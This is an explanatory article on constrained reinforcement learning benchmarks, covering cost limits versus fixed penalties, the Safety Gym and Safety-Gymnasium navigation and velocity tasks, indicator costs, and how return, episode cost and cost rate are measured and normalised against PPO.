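# Measuring safety in constrained reinforcement learning: Safety Gym and MuJoCo benchmarks, value-at-risk and PPO baselines

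## Reinforcement learning with costs and cost limits

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize reward while keeping a cost, which marks unsafe events, under a stated limit. The mathematical framework goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Methods for training neural networks under such limits followed from about 2017. Researchers compare them mostly on simulated robots, with costs for collisions, entering forbidden areas or moving too fast.

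### The learning loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent receives the state of the environment, which for a robot might include its joint angles, its velocity and the positions of nearby objects. The agent then chooses an action, such as a torque for each motor. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. If the sensors cover only part of the state, the agent uses that part, which is called the observation.

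The policy (π) is the agent's rule for picking actions. In current practice it is a neural network, and its choices are usually random by design. Given a state, the network outputs the mean of a normal distribution for each motor, and the program draws the torque from that distribution. The randomness makes the robot try new movements. Training adjusts the network's weights to make movements that turned out well more likely.

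An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a set number of steps or the robot falling over. The return is the total reward of an episode, either undiscounted or discounted. The undiscounted return is the plain sum over a fixed number of steps. The discounted return multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.995, a reward 200 steps ahead counts for 37 percent of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps ahead for less than 1 percent. Discounting keeps the sum finite when an episode has no end. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, notes that programmers often aim for the undiscounted return but still use discounting in the estimates that guide training.

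The starting state, the policy and the environment can all be random, so the return varies from episode to episode. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, the average over many episodes.

Policy-gradient methods, which most safety benchmarks use, also need to evaluate single actions, and they do so with two expected values. V(s) is the expected return from state s onward under the current policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The difference A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. If a robot's expected return is 12 in its current state and 15 if it turns left, then turning left has an advantage of +3.

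The exact V is unknown, so a second neural network, the critic, learns to predict it from the agent's returns. The algorithm raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of actions with a negative advantage, in proportion to the advantage's size. Using the advantage instead of the raw return removes much of the noise, because an action no longer gets credit for a good return that the state would have produced anyway. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual baseline, also limits how far one update can move the policy.

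### Safe exploration

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, and some errors can be dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the benchmark, gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At the start of training, the arm might flail at random because its policy contains no information about the task yet, and it could hit someone working nearby. A barrier or an automatic shut-off would be enough for this arm, but such simple measures are not always available for machines that work under a wider range of conditions.

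The safe exploration problem is how to keep unsafe events rare both during and after training. It is hard because the agent usually starts without knowing what is dangerous and, as *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes, has to explore to learn safe behaviour. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper behind Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue that standard methods that don't store past experience, such as PPO, can't reduce unsafe events below some minimum, because they must keep having them to keep learning about them.

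The experiments hurt nobody because they run in a simulator, usually MuJoCo (multi-joint dynamics with contact), a physics simulator that dates from 2012. MuJoCo reads a file that describes a robot's bodies, joints and motors, and at each step it computes how every part moves from the motor commands and the contacts. It does not define rewards or dangers. Benchmark designers add both, as Ray and colleagues did with the navigation tasks of Safety Gym. They expected that simulators would fail to capture complex interactions between machines and people and that training would shift to the real world, so they wanted to measure safety during training while mistakes were still harmless.

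### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the formal version of the learning loop: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions and a limit for each. With a single cost, which is the common case in the benchmarks, the environment issues a cost cₜ at every step beside the reward rₜ. Usually cₜ is 1 if the step was unsafe and 0 otherwise. The episode cost C is the sum of these numbers over the episode. For a cost limit d, the problem is:

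> maximise E[Σₜ rₜ] over policies π, subject to E[C] ≤ d, where C = Σₜ cₜ

E is the expected value under the policy. Policies that meet the limit form the feasible set, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. A person chooses the limit d, which has the same unit as the cost. Ray and colleagues set d = 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, which allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, or 2.5 percent of steps.

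That formula leaves out discounting, so an unsafe step counts the same whenever it occurs in the episode. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the CPO algorithm, defined the constraint with a discounted sum and used γ = 0.995 in its experiments. Under that discount, 25 unsafe steps at the start of a 1,000-step episode add up to a cost of 23.6, while the same 25 steps at the end add up to 0.18, so a robot that crashes late would look almost perfectly safe.

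Costs get their own value functions and advantages, and usually their own critic. In the robot example above, the left turn has a reward advantage of +3. If the turn leads past an obstacle, it may also raise the expected cost from 4 to 9, a cost advantage of +5. With a weight w on cost, the combined advantage is 3 − 5w, so the algorithm should make the turn more likely if w is below 0.6 and less likely if w is above 0.6.

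### Why a limit and not a fixed penalty

The simplest way to include safety would be to fix a weight w, subtract w times the cost from the reward, and run an ordinary algorithm. Ray and colleagues argued against this because a designer who knows the required level of safety cannot work out the matching weight before training. They also argued that a fixed weight, even one that eventually leads to a safe policy, does nothing to enforce the safety requirement during training.

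OpenAI's post explains why the penalty weight is hard to choose, using a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose a trip pays 10. Reckless driving completes 20 trips a day with 2 collisions, careful driving completes 12 trips with 0.1 collisions, and a parked car has no trips or collisions. With a fine of 30, reckless driving earns 200 − 60 = 140 and careful driving earns 120 − 3 = 117, so training favours reckless driving. With a fine of 2,000, careful driving earns 120 − 200 = −80 and the best policy is to stay parked. Careful driving wins for fines between about 42 and 1,200, but computing that range requires knowing how each style of driving performs, which is learned through training. If the pay per trip triples, both ends of the range triple too. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm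 adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

Achiam and colleagues saw the same two failures in an experiment. Their Ant-Circle task rewards a simulated four-legged robot for running around a circle of radius 10, and assigns a cost of 1 for each step on which the robot is more than 3 units to the left or right of the centre. Episodes lasted 500 steps and the cost limit was 10. They trained the robot with fixed penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50. With a weight of 1, the robot earned reward but incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. CPO, which computes a new weight at every update, reached a workable balance without a search over weights. The experiment shows that the outcome is sensitive to the weight, but not that every fixed weight fails, since they tried none between 1 and 5.

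In some problems, every fixed weight fails. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues for constraints across deep learning, give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where the objective is 0.87. Minimising cos x + w sin x instead gives x = π/2 for any w below 1, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For any w above 1 it gives x = 0, which meets the limit but has the worst possible objective. No fixed weight gives π/6, because a fixed weight can reach only trade-offs on the convex envelope of the curve of possible trade-offs, and this curve is concave, so only its endpoints lie on the envelope. Ramirez and colleagues did find the answer with a weight that adapts during training, though they needed a controller to damp its swings.

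A policy can choose at random at the start of each episode whether to behave recklessly or cautiously. Its expected return and expected cost are then weighted averages of those of the two behaviors, so the mixture can meet a limit on expected cost exactly. This is an unattractive kind of safety because some episodes are still reckless, which matters when choosing what to limit.

Even where a good weight exists, finding it takes repeated training. When Ramirez and colleagues needed to remove half of a network's parameters, searching for the right penalty weight took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can solve the same problem in one. They also see an advantage for accountability, because raising the limit d visibly relaxes the safety requirement, whereas lowering the weight w relaxes it just as much but can look like routine tuning. They limit their argument to non-negotiable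 requirements and accept that a penalty may be better for a soft preference, such as a smoother gait.

Another option is to penalise only the part of the expected cost that exceeds d. This brings the limit back into the formula, but we still have to choose a weight. *CSPO* (2026) notes that with a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, the penalised problem generally matches the constrained one only as the weight grows without bound. For example, if each extra unit of cost adds k units of return and the penalty is w times the squared excess, the best policy exceeds the limit by k/(2w). If k is positive, some excess remains at any finite weight. But very large weights make the training signal noisier and can make the policy too cautious.

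Ray and colleagues' second reason, control over safety during training, is weaker than the first. Writing E[C] ≤ d states the requirement but does not make early policies obey it. They acknowledged that the CMDP framework describes which policies are acceptable but provides no method for staying among them while learning. Methods that adjust the weight gradually, such as PPO-Lagrangian, can be expected to produce a feasible policy only once training has settled. The constraint still provides a standard for judging the training period.

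Ray and colleagues also answered a more basic objection, that somebody still has to write the cost function and may get it wrong, so constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. They replied that people can learn cost functions from human feedback just as they learn reward functions, and that a cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next. They offered this as a conjecture. Their benchmark experiments take the cost function as given, so good results don't show whether the right events carry a cost.

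### Limits on something other than the average

Suppose the coin-tossing policy takes 250 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode in its reckless mode and none in its cautious mode, and its biased coin picks the reckless mode one time in ten. The expected episode cost is 25, so the policy exactly meets the limit d = 25, although each episode costs either 0 or 250.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists the limit on expected episode cost as one of seven common formulations. The table applies the main ones to this policy, without discounting, along with two limits on the tail of the cost distribution.

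| What the limit applies to | Condition | Result for the coin-toss policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average episode cost | E[C] ≤ 25 | Meets it: 25 |
| Average cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ 0.025 for every t | Meets it, if unsafe steps fall evenly over the episode |
| Chance of any unsafe step | P(C > 0) ≤ 0.05 | Fails: 0.10 |
| Violation probability | P(C > 25) ≤ 0.05 | Fails: 0.10 |
| Average of the worst 5 percent of episodes | CVaR ≤ 25 | Fails: 250 |
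| Every episode | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | Fails |
| Every step | P(cₜ = 0) = 1 for every t | Fails |

CVaR stands for conditional value-at-risk. The limit on violation probability amounts to a limit on value-at-risk, the cost level exceeded in at most a chosen share of episodes.

The right type of cost limit depends on how harm accumulates. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station. Only the trip's total energy use matters, so a limit on the sum fits. Limiting the average over many trips is a poor guarantee, because the car is stranded whenever a single trip uses too much energy. For a robot arm next to a worker, even one contact may be too many, so the limit should apply at every step.

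Most of the well-known algorithms still limit the average cost, largely because it is mathematically convenient: the expected cost has the same form as the expected return. As Wachi and colleagues explain, the value of a weighted sum of reward and cost is the weighted sum of their values if both use the same discount, so existing critics and policy gradients need little change. Limits on the chance of any unsafe step are much harder to handle directly, and most work on them relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

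One common approximation limits the average number of unsafe steps instead of the probability of an unsafe episode. The chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a policy with E[C] ≤ 0.05 has at most a 5 percent chance of an unsafe episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and flying robots, builds this limit into the cost. For an episode of n steps and an allowed probability p, an unsafe step costs 1 − p/n and a safe step costs −p/n. The total is the number of unsafe steps minus p. When there is no discounting, keeping the average total at or below zero guarantees that the chance of an unsafe episode is at most p.

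The guarantee holds in only one direction, because a low chance of an unsafe episode does not ensure a low average cost. A policy that stays safe in 96 episodes out of 100 and spends all 1,000 steps of the other four in danger has a 4 percent chance of an unsafe episode but an average episode cost of 40. Using the average cost to bound that chance also requires a strict limit. To hold the chance to 5 percent, d has to be 0.05, which is one five-hundredth of the 25 that Ray and colleagues used.

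## Choosing environments and knowing what they count as unsafe

A limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode can be strict or lax, depending on which events the environment counts as unsafe. Most comparisons use navigation tasks and velocity tasks. In navigation tasks, which come from Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a robot drives past obstacles to reach a target. In velocity tasks, also from Safety-Gymnasium, a robot earns reward for moving fast but incurs a cost when it moves too fast.

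### Robots, tasks and obstacles in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built the Safety Gym benchmark from three robots, three tasks and five kinds of unsafe object. The robots differ mainly in how hard they are to control. Point moves in a plane, with one motor for turning and one for driving forwards and backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel, so even driving straight takes both motors. Doggo walks on four legs, each with three controls. Its designers shaped it so that random actions would keep it upright and move it around a little. In Ray and colleagues' tests, constrained algorithms still struggled to make Doggo walk and stay safe at once, so a poor Doggo score can come from trouble with walking or with safety.

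In the Goal task, the robot drives to a marked circle, which then moves to a random new location. In Button, it must touch whichever of several buttons is lit, and then another one lights up. In Push, it moves a box into a goal circle. The benchmark versions also reward progress towards the target, so the agent gets some feedback before its first success.

| Object | Description | Unsafe event | Where it carries a cost |
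|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Circle on the floor that the robot can drive through | Being inside it | All tasks, levels 1 and 2 |
| Vase | Small block that moves when hit | Touching or moving it | Goal, level 2 |
| Pillar | Fixed obstacle | Touching it | Push, level 2 |
| Button | Any button that is not lit | Pressing it | Button, levels 1 and 2 |
| Gremlin | Moving object | Touching it | Button, levels 1 and 2 |

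Level 0 has no unsafe objects and tests whether an algorithm can learn the task at all. Level 1 has some unsafe objects and level 2 has many. An environment's name combines its robot, task and level, as in PointGoal1. Three robots, three tasks and two levels with costs make 18 constrained environments, which Ray and colleagues call SG18.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" recommends SG6 for researchers with less computing power. SG6 consists of PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1. In the paper's experiments, Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, so one run in every SG18 environment takes 720 million steps, against 150 million for SG6. But four of the six environments use Point, four use the Goal task, and only one is at level 2, so an average over SG6 is weak evidence about crowded layouts or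 harder robots.

Safety Gym draws a new layout at the start of every episode. Ray and colleagues wanted to stop agents from memorising one safe route, which they saw as a weakness of earlier benchmarks. They reserved no layouts for testing, but the positions vary continuously, so an agent practically never meets the same layout twice.

By default, each kind of object produces its own 0-or-1 indicator cost. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues merged these costs into one, so a robot that stands in a hazard while touching a vase incurs a cost of 1, not 2. Users set the cost limit themselves in Safety Gym. Most papers use 25, a convention that started with these experiments.

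### Counting the cost of one episode

PointGoal1 is a common first test. According to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page *Goal*, each episode lasts 1,000 steps and starts with eight hazards and one vase at random positions in a square 3 units wide. The source code in the project's *Task Example* reserves a radius of 0.18 around each hazard. Eight circles of that size would cover about 9 percent of the square.

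The robot has no map. It receives 60 numbers: 12 readings of its own motion and orientation, and 16 readings, one per direction, for each of three kinds of object (goal, hazards and vases). The object readings come from simulated lidar, a distance scanner. Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* explains that each lidar detects only one kind of object. Unlike a real robot, the agent therefore never has to work out whether something ahead is a goal or a hazard.

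Suppose the robot crosses the edge of a hazard from step 61 to step 72 on the way to its first goal, which adds 12 to the cost. It reaches the goal at step 210, and the goal moves. On the way to the next one, the robot knocks the vase aside, which adds no cost because level 1 attaches none to the vase. From step 401 to step 419 it drives through another hazard, which adds 19. It then reaches several more goals by clear paths until the episode ends at step 1,000. The episode cost is C = 12 + 19 = 31.

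That is 6 above a limit of 25, but the policy can still meet the limit on average if its cost is lower in other layouts. Unsafe events never end an episode early, so the robot can keep collecting reward after any number of them.

At each step, the robot earns a progress reward of (D_last − D_now)β, where D_last and D_now are its distances to the goal before and after the step and β is a constant. It also earns a bonus on arrival. If a goal is 1.5 units away at first and 0.3 units away when the robot enters its circle, the progress rewards add up to 1.2β by any route. Ignoring discounting, a detour around a hazard therefore loses no progress reward, but it takes time, so the robot reaches fewer goals before step 1,000. When Ji and colleagues trained PPO on the reward alone, the robot spent an average of 48.2 steps per episode in hazards, nearly twice the usual limit.

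### From Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym controls the MuJoCo simulator through a Python library called mujoco-py, which has not been updated or supported since 2021. Safety Gym's own description, reproduced on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, marks the code as archived with no updates expected. Installing it has become tedious, and Ji and colleagues ran into errors from an outdated version of the numerical library NumPy. They built Safety-Gymnasium directly on MuJoCo, without mujoco-py, which doubled the speed of image rendering on a CPU.

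Ji and colleagues also adjusted the Point and Car robot models to reduce excessive shaking while they ran. As a result, PointGoal1 in Safety-Gymnasium is not quite the same task as PointGoal1 in Safety Gym. A new method tested in one suite therefore needs baselines from the same suite, not figures copied from a paper that used the other.

Safety-Gymnasium adds two navigation robots: Racecar, which steers with its front wheels like a real car, and Ant, which walks on four legs with eight motors. It also adds the Circle task to Goal, Button and Push, so five robots, four tasks and two levels give 40 constrained navigation environments. Other tasks give the agent only camera images, in settings such as a construction site or a racetrack, or have several agents each control part of one body. The suite also fixes Safety Gym's optional ray-tracing lidar, which failed to detect low objects. Safety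 Gym uses a simpler lidar by default, so the fault did not affect results with standard settings.

Safety-Gymnasium is ageing too. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium* listed version 1.2.0 at the top, published almost three years earlier. An Ecosyste.ms record from May 2025 dates the last code change to 27 February 2025. A stable benchmark doesn't need constant change, but Safety Gym became hard to install because the libraries it depended on changed. Anyone starting a comparison now should record the exact versions of Safety-Gymnasium, MuJoCo and NumPy, and keep a working copy.

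Speed is another reason to look beyond the standard version. Ji and colleagues included a small group of tasks for Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many copies of an environment in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). In these tasks, two robotic hands throw and catch a ball. A forefinger joint can bend sideways by up to 20 degrees in either direction, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 on each step when the joint is bent by more than 10 degrees. The group does not include the navigation and velocity tasks. Rebuilding them for a GPU simulator changes how contacts and friction work, so PPO and every method compared with it have to be run again there.

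Scores are also not comparable across physics engines, even if the task descriptions match. For example, *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) has 16 environments for constrained learning that run on PyBullet, a free simulator, so its scores can't be compared with MuJoCo scores.

### Speed limits for MuJoCo robots

The velocity tasks use six robots from Gymnasium, a standard library of reinforcement learning environments. They include HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, and Ant. Each earns more reward the faster it moves. For a threshold v_max, the cost at each step is

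> cₜ = 1 if speed > v_max, otherwise 0

Speed is √(vₓ² + v_y²) for Ant and Humanoid, which can move in any horizontal direction, and |vₓ| for robots that move along a line. Swimmer advances by wriggling from side to side, so its cost depends only on forward speed. One passage in Ji and colleagues' paper gives the speed itself as the cost, but their formula and the project's documentation use the indicator.

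Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* sets its speed thresholds at half the maximum speed PPO reached in a million training steps. HalfCheetah's threshold of 3.2096 metres per second thus implies a top speed of about 6.42. The designers chose the thresholds to force a conflict between reward and cost, not because anything dangerous happens to the robot at that speed. The thresholds also depend on how well their PPO agent had learned to run.

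The thresholds also changed between versions:

| Robot | Threshold in v0 (m/s) | Threshold in v1 (m/s) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.8795 | 3.2096 | +11% |
| Ant | 2.5745 | 2.6222 | +2% |
| Hopper | 0.37315 | 0.7402 | +98% |
| Walker2d | 1.7075 | 2.3415 | +37% |
| Humanoid | 2.3475 | 1.4149 | −40% |
| Swimmer | 0.04845 | 0.2282 | +371% |

A Humanoid that runs steadily at 2 metres per second has an episode cost near 0 under v0 and near 1,000 under v1. The name "Humanoid velocity" therefore doesn't specify the safety requirement unless a version or a threshold is given with it.

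Ji and colleagues found that PPO trained without costs exceeded the speed threshold on 933 of 1,000 steps with HalfCheetah and 944 with Ant, but only 171 with Swimmer. The conflict here is much stronger than in PointGoal1, but also simpler, because the agent can satisfy the limit by running more slowly, without having to avoid obstacles.

### Random layouts and repeatable runs

In a navigation task, the same trained policy can have very different episode costs, because some layouts leave a clear path to every goal and others put hazards in the way. Differences in layout alone can therefore produce an acceptable average cost with a few very costly episodes, as with the coin-toss policy. Such environments suit a study of the worst episodes.

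Velocity tasks have no layouts that vary between episodes. In Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, every episode starts in the same posture, apart from a little random noise in positions and speeds. The physics is deterministic, so any other randomness comes from how the policy samples its actions. Once training has settled, episodes look much alike, and the average cost is usually close to the cost of the worst episodes. A method that limits the tail of the cost distribution can therefore show little advantage over one that limits the mean.

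A robot that runs very close to its speed limit is an exception. A HalfCheetah that holds 3.20 metres per second has a cost of 0, and one that holds 3.22 has a cost of 1,000. A small disturbance can then change the cost of a whole episode while hardly changing the robot's movement.

Ji and colleagues saw this split in their experiments. Costs and rewards fluctuated strongly in the navigation tasks, where chance plays a large part, while the constrained methods behaved similarly in the velocity tasks. They wrote that all of the methods met the limit in the velocity tasks, but 4 of the 48 average costs in their table exceed the limit of 25, including one of about 60 for Humanoid. Velocity tasks are a useful first check that an algorithm can hold a limit, but success in them is weak evidence that it can avoid obstacles in unfamiliar places.

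The level number is not a reliable guide to difficulty either. For PPO without costs, Ji and colleagues measured an average episode cost of 48 in PointGoal1 and 159 in PointGoal2, with almost identical returns. The cost rose with the level there, as expected, but it fell from 181 in CarPush1 to 47 in CarPush2. They averaged over only ten evaluation rounds, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

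A trial run with unconstrained PPO is an easy way to check whether an environment is worth including. If PPO already meets the limit, the constraint has no effect. If PPO earns almost no reward, the comparison mostly measures which algorithms can learn the task. In the same results, DoggoPush1 nearly has both problems, with a cost of 32.7 and a return of 0.9.

Older papers used Circle and Gather, both from Achiam and colleagues' tests of CPO. In Gather, the robot earned reward for collecting apples and incurred a cost for touching bombs. Safety Gym kept Circle only as a debugging task, and Safety-Gymnasium brought it back as a full one. For a circle of radius r, the reward is

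> (x·v_y − y·vₓ) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − r|)

The numerator grows as the robot moves faster around the centre, and the denominator grows as it strays from the circle. The robot incurs a cost outside boundaries that never move, so an agent can learn one fixed safe path. Safety Gym's random layouts prevent this.

### What an indicator cost hides

In Safety Gym, a robot incurs a cost of 1 for a step whether it brushes against a vase or hits it at full speed. Ji and colleagues criticised this loss of information and argued that the cost should depend on how fast the vase moves after the collision. They also objected that the total is 1 however many dangers the agent touches at once, so it can't learn about them separately. However, their own velocity, Circle and robotic-hand tasks also use indicator costs.

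An indicator cost measures time spent in unsafe situations rather than damage, which can reward the wrong behaviour. A robot moving at 0.03 units per step crosses a hazard 0.36 units wide in 12 steps, while one moving at 0.012 units per step takes 30. The faster robot incurs the lower cost, although most people would consider it safer to move slowly through a dangerous area. Similarly, once HalfCheetah is over its speed threshold, running at 6 metres per second incurs the same cost per step as running at 3.3 and earns more reward. Ignoring the time it takes to accelerate, it therefore earns the most reward by running as fast as it can during the 25 steps it is allowed over the threshold.

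Measures of the worst episodes also don't account for how severe each unsafe step is. They rank episodes by the number of unsafe steps, so an episode with one violent crash ranks below one in which the robot rests gently against a pillar for a minute.

Indicator costs are popular because people can understand the limit. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), from researchers at the games company Ubisoft, recommends using only indicator costs because they make the desired behaviour easier to specify. With an indicator, the limit is a number of unsafe steps. If the cost instead grows with impact speed, a limit of 25 could mean one hard crash or a hundred light touches. A designer would have to run experiments to learn what the limit permits, which brings back part of the difficulty of choosing a penalty weight.

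Safety-Gymnasium lets users change the cost formula of any object, but doing so makes their results incomparable with published ones. It is better to keep the indicator for the constraint and record impact speed, or speed above the threshold, as an extra measurement. Safety Gym returns a separate cost for each kind of object, so a tester can report the costs from hazards and gremlins separately without changing what the agent learns from.

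### Who decides what is unsafe

These details support the objection that hand-written costs merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that a written safety rule can leave out something harmful or accidentally encourage harm. PointGoal1 has both problems. Its cost function ignores the vase and assigns a lower cost to crossing hazards at speed. Both are harmless in a simulator, and the designers left the vase out on purpose, but this training would not discourage a robot from hitting a real vase.

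In their reply, they also argued that separating what to do from what to avoid makes learning easier, since algorithms that exploit the known structure of a problem tend to need less data. Safety Gym can be used to test their conjecture that prohibitions carry over to new tasks, by training an agent on one task, changing the task while keeping the same dangers, and checking whether the agent still avoids them. They also suggested using the benchmark to study agents that learn safety requirements from human data.

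The conjecture is reasonable for a rule that describes a harm, such as not hitting people, because such a rule can transfer between robots. It fits the velocity tasks poorly because each threshold is a number tuned for one robot and is meaningless for any other. The threshold for HalfCheetah, for example, is fourteen times the threshold for Swimmer.

Even a cost function that labels the right events may be a poor signal to train on. He, Zhao and Liu observed that constrained methods fail to eliminate violations even with a cost limit of zero, and their analysis suggests that the cost function is an important reason. Their method, AutoCost, which they tested on Safety Gym, automatically searches for cost functions that help an agent reach zero violations. Because an agent may then train on a different cost function from the one used in testing, a fair comparison has to count every method's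 unsafe steps with the same original cost function.

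## Measuring average return, average cost and cost rate

Ray and colleagues published Safety Gym with a scoring protocol that measures the reward an agent earns, its unsafe steps per episode, and its unsafe steps over all of training. Later papers scaled these numbers differently but mostly kept the approach.

### The three measures

> average return: J_r = E[Σₜ rₜ]
>
> average episode cost: J_c = E[C] = E[Σₜ cₜ]
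>
> cost rate: ρ = total cost during training / total environment steps during training

None of the sums is discounted. Researchers estimate J_r and J_c for the current policy by averaging over episodes. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, the Point and Car robots collected 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, between updates, so each average is fairly noisy.

The cost rate covers every step since training began, including the early ones, when the agent still performs poorly. Ray and colleagues wanted to measure the harm done during learning, so they argued that the rate should count all of the agent's experience, not only separate test episodes.

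If every episode lasts T steps and the average training episode exactly meets the cost limit d, the cost rate ρ is d/T. With d = 25 and T = 1,000, this is 0.025. At that rate, a run of 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, has 250,000 unsafe steps. A run of the same length with 180,000 unsafe steps has a cost rate of 0.018, or an average of 18 unsafe steps per episode.

Some papers use "cost rate" differently. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) defines an "episodic cost rate", the share of unsafe steps in a test episode, and a "total cost rate", which is the Safety Gym measure. An agent that is often unsafe during training but safe by the end has a high total rate and a low episodic rate, so a table headed "cost rate" needs a definition.

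### The case for cost rate, and its blind spots

Ray and colleagues expected the choice of cost rate to be controversial. They argued mainly that it corresponds directly to safety outcomes, since a lower rate means fewer unsafe events. Total cost does too, but it grows with the length of the run, which makes runs of different lengths hard to compare. They also chose not to count only the cost above the limit, because equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk, whether or not they exceed a threshold.

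They acknowledged that comparing runs of very different lengths is still imperfect. Suppose a robot averages 100 unsafe steps per episode for the first million steps of training and 10 per episode after that. After 2 million steps, it has taken 110,000 unsafe steps and its cost rate is 0.055, more than twice the break-even value. After 10 million steps, the total has risen to 190,000, but the cost rate has fallen to 0.019, below break-even, even though the early harm is the same. It is therefore best to compare cost rates after equal numbers of steps.

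Cost rate also hides instability. A run that alternates between episode costs of 0 and 50 has a cost rate of 0.025, the same as a run with a steady cost of 25. Ray and colleagues conceded that the unstable run is clearly less desirable. If the swings come from changes in the policy, the final score depends on when training stops.

They had rejected counting only the excess over the limit, but that measure would distinguish the two runs. The alternating run exceeds the limit by 25 in half of its episodes, so its average excess is 12.5, while the steady run's is zero. OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, measures such swings by the largest violation and by how often the cost stays below the limit.

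The average cost of a finished policy can hide episodes that exceed the limit. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) tested PPO-Lagrangian on a Safety Gym driving task with a limit of 10 percent unsafe steps. The policy averaged 9.8 percent at the end of training, but 47 of 100 test episodes exceeded the limit. Averages also don't show how unsafe steps cluster. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* criticises them for treating rare severe events and frequent mild ones alike.

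### Scores relative to PPO

Raw returns are hard to average across environments. PPO without a constraint earned about 26 in PointGoal1 and about 7,000 in the HalfCheetah velocity task in Ji and colleagues' tests, so HalfCheetah would dominate any plain average. Ray and colleagues therefore scaled each measure by the result of unconstrained PPO in the same environment:

> normalised return = J_r / J_r(PPO)
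>
> normalised violation = max(0, J_c − d) / max(10⁻⁶, J_c(PPO) − d)
>
> normalised cost rate = ρ / ρ(PPO)

PPO's return and cost were averaged over the last five epochs to reduce noise. An epoch is one round of collecting data and updating the policy. The cost rate already covers the whole run, so its final value was used.

Suppose the cost limit is 25, PPO has an average episode cost of 60, and a constrained agent has an average episode cost of 32. PPO is 35 over the limit and the constrained agent is 7 over, so the constrained agent's normalised violation is 7/35 = 0.2, meaning its excess cost is 80 percent lower than PPO's. An agent at or below the limit scores 0.

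The violation score depends on PPO's cost as well as the agent's. If PPO had a cost of 200, the same agent would score 7/175 = 0.04, although its behaviour is no safer. The formula breaks down where PPO already meets the limit, because the denominator is then 10⁻⁶ and an agent that exceeds the limit by 1 scores a million. The trial run with unconstrained PPO identifies such environments before their scores distort an average.

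The normalised cost rate that corresponds to meeting the limit depends on PPO's cost rate. A raw cost rate of 0.025, which exactly meets the limit, normalises to 0.42 if PPO's cost rate is 0.06 and to 0.125 if it is 0.2. Readers therefore need the raw cost rate to see whether training met the limit on average.

Dividing by PPO's return exaggerates differences between methods when that return is small. In Safety-Gymnasium's PointPush1, PPO earned only 0.82 and RCPO, a constrained method, earned 4.35, so RCPO's normalised return is 5.30. The same difference of 3.53 units would add only 0.13 to a normalised score in PointGoal1. A single pushing task can therefore dominate an average over many environments.

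### Scores relative to the cost limit

Many later papers divide the average episode cost by the limit, so a score above 1.00 is a violation. With a limit of 25, an agent with an average cost of 32 scores 32/25 = 1.28, regardless of PPO's results.

| PPO's cost | Agent's cost | Limit | Normalised violation | Cost divided by limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 1.00 |
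| 60 | 32 | 25 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| 200 | 32 | 25 | 0.04 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 26 | 25 | 1,000,000 | 1.04 |

Ji and colleagues used this scaling for Safety-Gymnasium but still divided returns by PPO's return. In PointGoal1, their PPO-Lagrangian agent had an average cost of 37.6, or 1.50 on this scale. On the older violation scale, the same result is 0.54, given PPO's average cost of 48.2. A reader who confuses the two scales could take 0.54 to mean that the agent used about half of its cost limit, when it exceeded the limit by half.

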